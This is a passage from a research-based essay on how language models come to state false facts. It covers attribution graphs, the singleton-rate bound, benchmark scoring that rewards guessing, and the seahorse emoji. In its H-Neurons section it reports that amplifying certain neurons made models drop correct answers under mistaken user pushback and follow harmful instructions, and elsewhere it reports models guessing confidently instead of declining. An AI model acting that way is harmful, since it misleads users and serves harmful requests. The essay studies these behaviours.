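The circuit explains why the model answered, but not why it chose this paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it guessed from the paper's fame and Karpathy's connection with deep learning. This is plausible, but their steering experiments on the Karpathy question test whether the model answers, not how it chose the title.

Other explanations fit the circuit equally well. In 2014, Karpathy was the lead author of the paper "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks". The model may have started from that title and produced a more famous one that shares most of its words. Karpathy's name may also have appeared near the ImageNet paper in many course notes and reference lists in the training data. Researchers could test some of these possibilities by suppressing features for deep learning in general, or features specific to Karpathy, and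 checking whether the title changed.

An older study by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) addresses more directly how a model comes to give a wrong answer instead of the right one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, they tested three models on about 80,000 incomplete statements, such as one that leaves out the country Paris is the capital of. Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into two steps. MLPs in the lower layers retrieve many attributes of the subject, and attention in the upper layers then selects the one that fits the question. Yu and colleagues wanted to know which step had failed when a model gave a false answer.

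They converted the MLPs' output at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. They attributed a wrong answer to retrieval if the right answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, and to selection if it did.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors blamed on retrieval | Errors blamed on selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
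| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Retrieval failures usually involved obscure subjects and often produced nonsensical answers. In selection failures, the subject tended to be more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one. To check that the two steps caused the errors, Yu and colleagues disturbed the input until the model ranked the true answer higher, then transferred individual pieces of internal activity between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The lower MLPs mattered most for the retrieval errors.

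The top 1% is a generous threshold. For Llama-2 it includes 320 tokens, and a large country's name might be among them for almost any geography question. The selection figures may therefore include some cases where the model had not retrieved the fact in any useful sense.

The Karpathy answer looks more like a selection error because the false title is closely connected to his field. To confirm this, researchers would have to check whether the title of a paper he did write was also available inside the model. Titles are much harder to study this way than countries, because a title takes many tokens and several different titles would be correct. Yu and colleagues also looked only at which answer a model gave, so their results don't explain why it answered instead of declining.

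None of this identifies a training document. An attribution graph traces the path from the prompt's tokens to the output with the model's parameters taken as given, so it contains no information about the text that shaped them. In principle, someone with the training data could use the "known answer" features as the direction that Concept Influence needs, and search for the training examples that made Karpathy's name familiar to the model.

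### What the graph leaves out

Some of the steering experiments did not go as Lindsey and colleagues expected. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. More generally, steering had interesting effects only when it was very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. In terms of the invented sums above, the table is probably missing other inputs, and some of them may be large.

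The graph also doesn't explain why attention moves particular information between tokens, though it includes the information moved. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this can leave out with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. If Yu and colleagues are right that attention selects the answer from the attributes a model has retrieved, the model may have chosen the ImageNet paper largely through steps that the graph does not trace.

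*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a method for tracing why attention focuses on particular tokens. The method doesn't need an imitation of the model and could help with questions like this one, but only for researchers with access to the model's internal activity, which Anthropic does not publish for Claude.

The graph also shows only active features by default. This is a serious problem for explaining fabricated facts, because the explanation in the Karpathy case depends on "can't answer" features that were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about known and unknown names. Without the Batkin question, they would have had to find them among millions of inactive features. Explaining another false answer this way requires a similar question that the same model declines.

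The graph's connections predict what happens in the real model reasonably well, but not exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features, the effects on later features had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also made the same changes in the corrected imitation and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

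Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and a biased sample. The Karpathy case therefore shows that a familiar name can lead to a false answer in this way, but not how often it does. Many of a model's false answers might have other causes, and the paper would be less likely to include those cases if the method could not explain them.

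Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, and that checking it can take longer. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, builds the graphs for any model that already has suitable transcoders and lets users steer the model's features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the features, but its tests cover one model and a small set of tasks. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

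With graphs that are easier to produce, researchers could study many answers at once. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers by Gemma 3 4B to questions about images. It reports average differences in properties of the graphs, such as the number of layers a pathway crosses. Such averages might help detect false answers, but they don't explain any particular one.

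### Is declining the default in other models?

Most of the follow-up research uses openly available models much smaller than current commercial ones, and its results don't all agree with Anthropic's account. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, concludes that Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answers by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal. This is the opposite of the default Anthropic describes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei asked Qwen 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. He then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for signs of each behaviour. Several features marked refusals, including one that promotes their usual opening word, "As". The features most associated with wrong answers concerned only topics, phrasing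 and format.

His questions may partly explain the disagreement. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Qwen may therefore have been responding to recent dates, while Anthropic studied responses to unfamiliar names. The search could also have missed something, since the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity. But the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei classes Llama, like Claude and Gemma, as a model that declines by default.

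His steering experiments also show why it matters whether researchers look at a model's first word or its whole answer. He took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its internal activity towards refusal just before it began to write. When the push was slightly smaller than the normal size of that activity, 97% of the answers opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% went on to decline. The others continued into an answer, as a person might write "As of 2024" and then state a fact. Forcing Qwen to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, led to about the same share of refusals.

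Anthropic's graph for the Batkin question also explains only how a response begins, in this case the first token of an apology. This is probably less of a problem for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because an answer that opens with "I apologize" is more likely to be a refusal than one that opens with "As", and because the steering on the Karpathy question eventually produced a refusal.

Pushing Qwen away from refusal had results closer to Anthropic's. At the strongest setting, Qwen gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had originally declined, while 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. Switching off refusal led the model to invent facts rather than reveal facts it had been withholding. With Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes towards refusal turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions. Llama gave too few wrong answers for a clear test.

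Behavioural tests also suggest that a model's knowledge and its readiness to answer can vary separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave responses that matched the entity's description 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40% of the questions and GPT-5-Mini 49.67%. These figures are consistent with a separate mechanism for declining, but also with many mechanisms other than the one Anthropic describes.

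*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) likewise treats hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. It focuses on cases where a model answers despite internal signals that the question is unanswerable. The Karpathy case differs slightly because the signals for declining were suppressed.

A model's "I don't know" features can respond to things other than missing knowledge. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal results, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the role, it answered correctly. In the graph, features for role-playing as a child and a feature for difficult problems strengthened the "I don't know" features. A refusal is therefore no more reliable than an answer for judging what the model has learned.

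Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. When training Llama 3, Meta generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and he finds no equivalent in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues quote Gemma 2's developers as saying they also used training examples that encourage refusals. The difference between the models may therefore depend on which questions the developers chose for those examples and how many examples they used, not just on whether they taught the model to decline.

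## Birthdays mentioned once: why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from September 2025, begins by testing whether a model knows the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. He and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the date and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew one, so it could have declined.

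The researchers also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

The same question can produce a different date each time, so it would be hard to trace "15-06" to a document. The researchers ask instead why training leads a model to name a date at all. They argue that pretraining makes a base model guess about facts missing from its training data, and that most tests of finished models then reward guessing. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

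### Judging a statement and producing one

The argument about pretraining has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone with a model that produces valid statements can also use it to judge whether a statement is valid, so producing them is at least as hard as judging them.
2. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from other facts.
3. Pretraining makes a model calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match frequencies in the training text.
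4. A base model therefore makes errors about arbitrary facts, at about the singleton rate or more. The singleton rate is the share of facts of one kind in the training data that appear exactly once.

To turn a model into a judge, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model counts as labelling a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that:

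error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises because each half of the test set carries half the weight. If the model gives one false statement a probability above the threshold, that adds 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate, but the model also produces the statement more than 1/|E| of the time, over twice as much. Suppose instead that it gives many true statements a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training text. The true ones are too few and too improbable to make up that share, so most of the low-probability statements it produces are false.

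The formula is easy to check for one person whose birthday the training text never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. With no evidence favouring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It therefore misjudges the half of the test set that is true, and its misjudgement rate is 1/2. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of picking a date at random, which is 364/365, also 99.7%.

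The term δ is the gap between how often the model's own statements have a probability above the threshold and how often statements in the training text do. If there is a gap, scaling all the high probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to close it. A model can have a δ of zero without knowing any birthdays, for example by giving every possible statement the same probability.

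### Estimating how many birthdays are missing

Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%.

This number can also be used to estimate how many birthdays the text lacks. If someone removes one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200, in which case the remaining 999 don't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources would therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone the text doesn't cover. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, so it is known as Good–Turing estimation.

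A model can memorise all 1,000 statements, including the 200 that appear once. The errors come from people the statements don't mention. If 1,000 new questions were drawn in the same way, about 200 would concern these people, and a model that picked dates at random would get about 199 of those wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This could be misread as saying that the errors are about the birthdays mentioned once. The formal definition of the singleton rate also divides the number of birthdays mentioned once by the number of statements, not the number of people. If the text gave 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's ten times each, it would contain 8,200 statements, and the singleton rate would be 2.4%, not 20%.

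The full bound has three correction terms and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next term accounts for randomness in which statements ended up in the training text. With 1,000 statements, it is about 240 percentage points, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The 20% in the small example is therefore an estimate rather than a proven minimum. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 1.5 points, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, minus δ.

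Kalai and colleagues also prove, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate. Their proof uses a model that memorises every birthday in the training text and picks one at random for everyone else. If the training text includes replies such as "I don't know", the model gives them as often as they appear there and guesses the rest of the time. Adding such replies therefore doesn't remove the errors on questions that the text would normally answer.

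Miao and Kearns tested the theory with controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less calibrated and in some cases hallucinated half as often. Both results fit the theory. But outsiders don't know what share of facts appears only once in commercial training data, so they can't use the theory to predict a particular commercial model's error rate.

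### Errors that rarity does not explain

A singleton rate near zero makes the bound uninformative, but it doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which training text repeats constantly. But invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though training text also repeats the titles of books and articles, on personal web pages, in reference lists and in library catalogues. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

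This may be closer to what happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write. His papers are widely cited, so rarity doesn't explain the false answer well.

The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, and that one person's birthday carries no information about another's. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for many other facts. For example, someone's name is some evidence of where they were born.

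Another difficulty is defining what counts as an error. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no separate notion of truth. A fact is any statement that could occur in the documents the training text comes from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by defining errors as plausible falsehoods and assuming that the training text contains none.

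### Do models have to hallucinate?

The researchers argue that hallucination is not structurally inevitable, although the website Live in the Future describes their *Nature* paper as showing that it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which the bound permits because the program's δ is large. According to the passage's heading, hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

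Post-training often makes δ larger. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to decline can therefore have an error rate below the singleton rate, so the bound doesn't reliably predict how often an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT will invent a birthday.

It is less clear whether the bound applies to models that search the web. The 2025 paper claims that its analysis covers them, and the general inequality does, because it holds for any set of probabilities. But the proof of the singleton bound assumes that the model's output is independent of every birthday missing from its training text, and a model that looks up the date breaks that assumption. If the search finds nothing, the model can still either guess or decline.

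*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reviews several broader claims of impossibility. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable true answer, and show that no model can learn every computable function. This proves that every model will make some errors, but not that it has to invent birthdays. Banerjee and colleagues argue from the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case, that models can't detect all their own hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough good data.

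Karpowicz's theorems treat a model's components as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. He proves that when they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can simultaneously be truthful, avoid unearned confidence, use every relevant component and give the best available answer. He stresses that this shows only that the model is more confident than its components justify, not that its answer is false.

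In Karpowicz's example, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information that the talks took place but not how they ended. It could reply that the talks took place and that it lacks information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this reply as falling short because users may find it unsatisfying, but it contains no fabricated fact. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that avoids fabricated facts by giving less satisfying answers.

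### What a guess is worth in a test

Models still guess after post-training, even when they could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores zero.

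If a wrong answer costs L points and a right one has probability p, the expected score is:

p − L × (1 − p)

Declining always scores zero, so answering is better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This confidence threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
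|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The researchers reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model gives each response a score out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

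The scoring rule determines which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would average −0.56 points per question, compared with −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

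When the prompt stated that declining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so declining had mostly prevented errors.

The arithmetic shows that these tests reward guessing, but not that they cause assistants to guess. To test for that cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The experiments in *Nature* changed only the prompts and the way already trained models produced their answers. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always choose the model with the highest accuracy score.

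### How often recent models guess

The *Nature* paper reports SimpleQA tests that the researchers ran on four larger models in February 2026. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
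|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Gemini and Claude gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, although Gemini answered far more questions correctly. When Gemini didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, whereas Claude declined to answer about half the time. That fits Anthropic's finding that an earlier Claude model declines by default, but differences in post-training could produce the same pattern in other ways.

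The safeguard cut errors for every model, but it also lowered accuracy by withholding some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding such rules to existing tests.

Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models responded to the penalties but remained much too confident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

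These four models date from 2025. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, Live in the Future reports 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test. These can't both be shares of all questions. If the 86% covers only the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. By the same measure, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on SimpleQA would be 97%, though only 28% of its answers were wrong. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a secondary source and the two tests use different questions, so the comparison shows only how much a "hallucination rate" depends on its denominator.

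### Neurons that predict a false answer

If guessing begins in pretraining, base models may already contain signs of it. In *H-Neurons*, a 2025 study from Tsinghua University, Gao, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts a false answer.

The researchers collected correct and false answers to TriviaQA questions from six openly available models. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's total output while the model produced the words of the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to tell correct from false answers, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, whose activity points to a false answer, are the H-Neurons. The classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model.

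The table shows the range of the classifiers' accuracy across the six models, compared with the accuracy of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Questions | Random neurons | H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56–68% | 70–84% |
| NQ-Open | 53–60% | 63–72% |
| Biomedical questions | 53–67% | 66–76% |
| Questions about invented things | 51–81% | 43–97% |

The classifiers learned only from TriviaQA, so their results on biomedical questions suggest that they detect something fairly general. Results were uneven on invented things, such as a medicine named "volor pri octacap". The classifier for Llama-3.3-70B was right 96.7% of the time, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than with random neurons. Classifiers using random neurons also did better than chance in most cases, so the information is not confined to a few neurons.

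To test what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to rely on misleading text in the prompt. It also made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user wrongly challenged it, and to follow harmful instructions. The effect was stronger in the three smaller models, and some models became less compliant at intermediate settings. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that guessing is one form of it.

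This claim is broader than the experiments support. Accepting a false premise is close to inventing a fact, but following harmful instructions is a different failure. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so changing the same neurons could affect both behaviours even if no single tendency causes both.

Gao and colleagues also applied the H-Neurons from the finished models to the corresponding base models. They report that the neurons still predicted false answers there and conclude that the neurons form during pretraining, which they present as empirical support for the theory of Kalai and colleagues. The result does support the claim that something related to false answers is present before post-training. But the theory predicts an error rate for any calibrated base model, regardless of its neurons, so finding these neurons doesn't test the bound. The neurons might also be responding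 to unfamiliar subjects, in which case they would predict errors without causing them.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Before these studies, researchers suspected that post-training teaches models to make things up. If a developer trains a model to answer questions whose answers it didn't learn in pretraining, the model may learn to state facts it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Developers could avoid much of this increase by stopping fine-tuning early.

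According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions take the same form as the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those examples contained confident dates, the model will tend to give one too. By the same logic, examples with the answer "I don't know" should teach it to decline. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes other research that found a different remedy, in which fine-tuning on facts the model probably already knew gave better accuracy than using all the data.

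Later work has begun to connect the content of particular errors to newly learned facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2025 study in which names that a model had just learned as answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A false answer containing such a name could be traced to the fine-tuning example that introduced it, even though that example was unrelated to the question.

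Fine-tuning on new facts can't fully explain guessing, because the bound applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning may instead determine how often a finished model answers confidently when it is uncertain.

### The rate of errors but not the date

None of this explains why DeepSeek-V3 produced "15-06". The theory predicts how often a base model will give a wrong birthday, and it treats all wrong dates the same. In the proof, the model picks each date with equal probability, but real models probably favour some dates over others. Many databases and online forms use 1 January as a placeholder, which might be why "01-01" came up. Researchers could investigate by asking an open model the same question several hundred times and comparing how often it gives each date with how often that date occurs in its training text.

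A birthday that the model memorised from a single obituary depends on one document, like the tennis answer in the ten-sentence example. A guess at a birthday the model never read is more like the basketball answer.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is an easy way to look for such guesses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. If a model gave the same wrong birthday every time, the error would need a different explanation, such as a false statement in the training text or a strong association with somebody else's birthday.

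## The seahorse emoji: one false belief with two possible origins

A model that has no information about a birthday tends to give a different date each time it is asked. But in 2025, users found that models from several developers repeatedly said, when asked, that there was a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, and the models then failed to produce it.

Emoji are small pictures that computers treat as text characters. The Unicode standard gives each one a number, and phones and websites draw the matching picture. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), Unicode has never included a seahorse, and neither did the early sets from the Japanese phone companies SoftBank (1997) and NTT DoCoMo (1999). In 2018, Unicode declined a proposal to add one.

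### What the models did

After a post on X in September 2025 showed ChatGPT failing when asked about the seahorse emoji, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) informally tested other models. In one run, Kimi K2 answered yes and offered a unicorn. It then corrected itself, offered a horse's face three times, and stated that there was no official seahorse emoji. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, offered a dinosaur, described it as part of the fish family, and did not correct itself. Some answers were much longer. One on Artificial Analysis's website goes through dozens of animals and objects and gives map coordinates for the emoji.

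Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, published the best-known analysis, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She asked several models 100 times each whether a seahorse emoji exists, yes or no. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes every time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in the great majority of runs. SeahorseBench is less useful for measuring rates because the results of its 360 model calls are reported as "delusion scores", which average 126.83 and so can't be the percentage of wrong answers.

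Models sometimes add false details to the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Opper, a software vendor, publishes panels in which several models vote on the same question. In one panel, GPT-5 stated that the seahorse emoji had the code point U+1F99F and was added in Emoji 11.0 in 2018. That code point belongs to the mosquito emoji, which was added that year. In the same panel, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered that there was no seahorse emoji.

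The models' answers therefore contain two errors: the claim that the emoji exists, and the horse or fish produced in its place. Vogel's analysis of a model's internal activity is mainly about the second.

### Reading a provisional word at each layer

Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced as a simple but partial way to look inside a language model. A transformer normally computes its probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. It compares its internal activity at that point, a long list of numbers, with another list that belongs to each token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's score. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, as if the model had to stop there and answer:

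probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(O × h)

Here h is the internal activity at layer ℓ, and O is a table with one row for each token. Multiplying them gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Yu and colleagues used a version of this method that also rescales the activity to check whether the right answer had appeared inside a model that gave a wrong one.

Vogel examined Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect, and found readings such as "sea" and "horse" in the later layers, along with a fragment that begins many emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes this as an internal combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (Science Surf, 2025) credits Brian Huang with comparing it to word2vec, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers. Adding the lists for two words can give a list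 for their combined meaning.

The same procedure works well for a fish, because the activity for "fish" plus "emoji" closely matches a token, or a short series of tokens, that displays one. No series of tokens displays a seahorse, because Unicode has no number for a seahorse emoji. Softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the tokens that exist, so another token gets the largest share.

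A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the internal activity consists of three numbers: 1.0 for "sea", 1.2 for "horse" and 2.0 for "emoji". Each token's score is the sum of the numbers for its properties.

| Possible output | Score | Probability | Probability if Unicode had a seahorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2 | 46% | 20% |
| Fish emoji | 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 37% | 17% |
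| The word "seahorse" | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 17% | 8% |
| Seahorse emoji | 1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 | – | 55% |

The horse ranks first, only slightly ahead of the fish. If the number for "horse" were 0.9, the fish would rank first. This may be why different models produce different animals.

Once the model has produced a horse, the horse becomes part of the input for the next token. The text now contains a promise of a seahorse followed by a horse, and a likely continuation is a correction such as "Wait, no". After the correction, a seahorse is again the likely continuation, and the model goes through the same steps. The loop ends if the model outputs a statement that there is no such emoji, ends its answer with a substitute, or runs out of space. The loop doesn't always start. In another of Opper's panels, one GPT-5 response contained a unicorn and the claim that the seahorse had been typed as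 requested.

This explanation of the substitution is convincing, but the logit lens has limits. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), a study of how models represent the same meaning in different languages, notes that the lens is suited to identifying single tokens, and therefore mostly uses words that one token can identify. Many emoji take several tokens, so the lens shows them only in pieces. The lens also shows only what the model's activity resembles. To find out what that activity causes, researchers would have to alter the "sea" or "horse" part and see whether the model produced a different animal.

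Spicker goes further and argues that the failure isn't an ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output vocabulary is inadequate. He concludes that no amount of factual training data would help. This could explain why the model outputs a different emoji, but not why it says a seahorse emoji exists. Whether Unicode contains a seahorse is a fact about the world, and GPT-5 got it wrong in Opper's panel even though it didn't have to produce the emoji. A model that had learned the fact could answer no, as o3 did.

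### Copied from people, or worked out from other animals?

The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's two explanations for why models say the emoji exists. Models may have learned the claim from the many people who believe it. Or it may be what she calls "a convergent belief", which people and models both reach because so many other sea animals have an emoji.

Emojipedia describes Reddit threads and TikTok videos in which people insist that they remember a seahorse emoji, often as a small seahorse with a curled tail, facing left. It calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. If the training data included such posts, it contained the same false claim that the model makes.

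However, the existence of these posts doesn't show that the models learned from them. Nobody has published how many were in the training data of GPT-5 or Claude, and some pages on the subject say there is no such emoji. The forum discussion *Is there an actual seahorse emoji?*, from September 2025, is also too recent to have taught the claim to models that were already making it. Discussions from that month onwards may be reactions to the chatbots.

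The phrase "seahorse emoji" is little help in tracing the false belief's origin, because anybody could put it together, unlike "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-5's false details don't reveal the origin either. The number U+1F99F is unlikely to come from a person's false memory of the emoji, but a model could copy the claim that the emoji exists from people and invent the rest.

The existing set of emoji supports the second explanation. Unicode has a fish, a tropical fish, a blowfish, a shark, a dolphin, a whale, an octopus, a jellyfish and coral. A model that had learned a rule such as "familiar sea animals have an emoji" would be right about most of the sea animals users mention, but wrong about the seahorse. The rule would work less well for obscure animals. Scientific American's *What's Missing from the Emoji Animal Kingdom?* reports on a study that found emoji give a seriously skewed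 picture of the natural world, and names tardigrades and flatworms among the neglected creatures.

People seem to fill such gaps too. In the September 2025 discussion, one person was sure there was a hiking emoji that showed a figure taking a step with a walking stick, and was surprised to learn that there isn't one. That person could have formed the memory from the many emoji of people doing sports, without copying it from anyone else.

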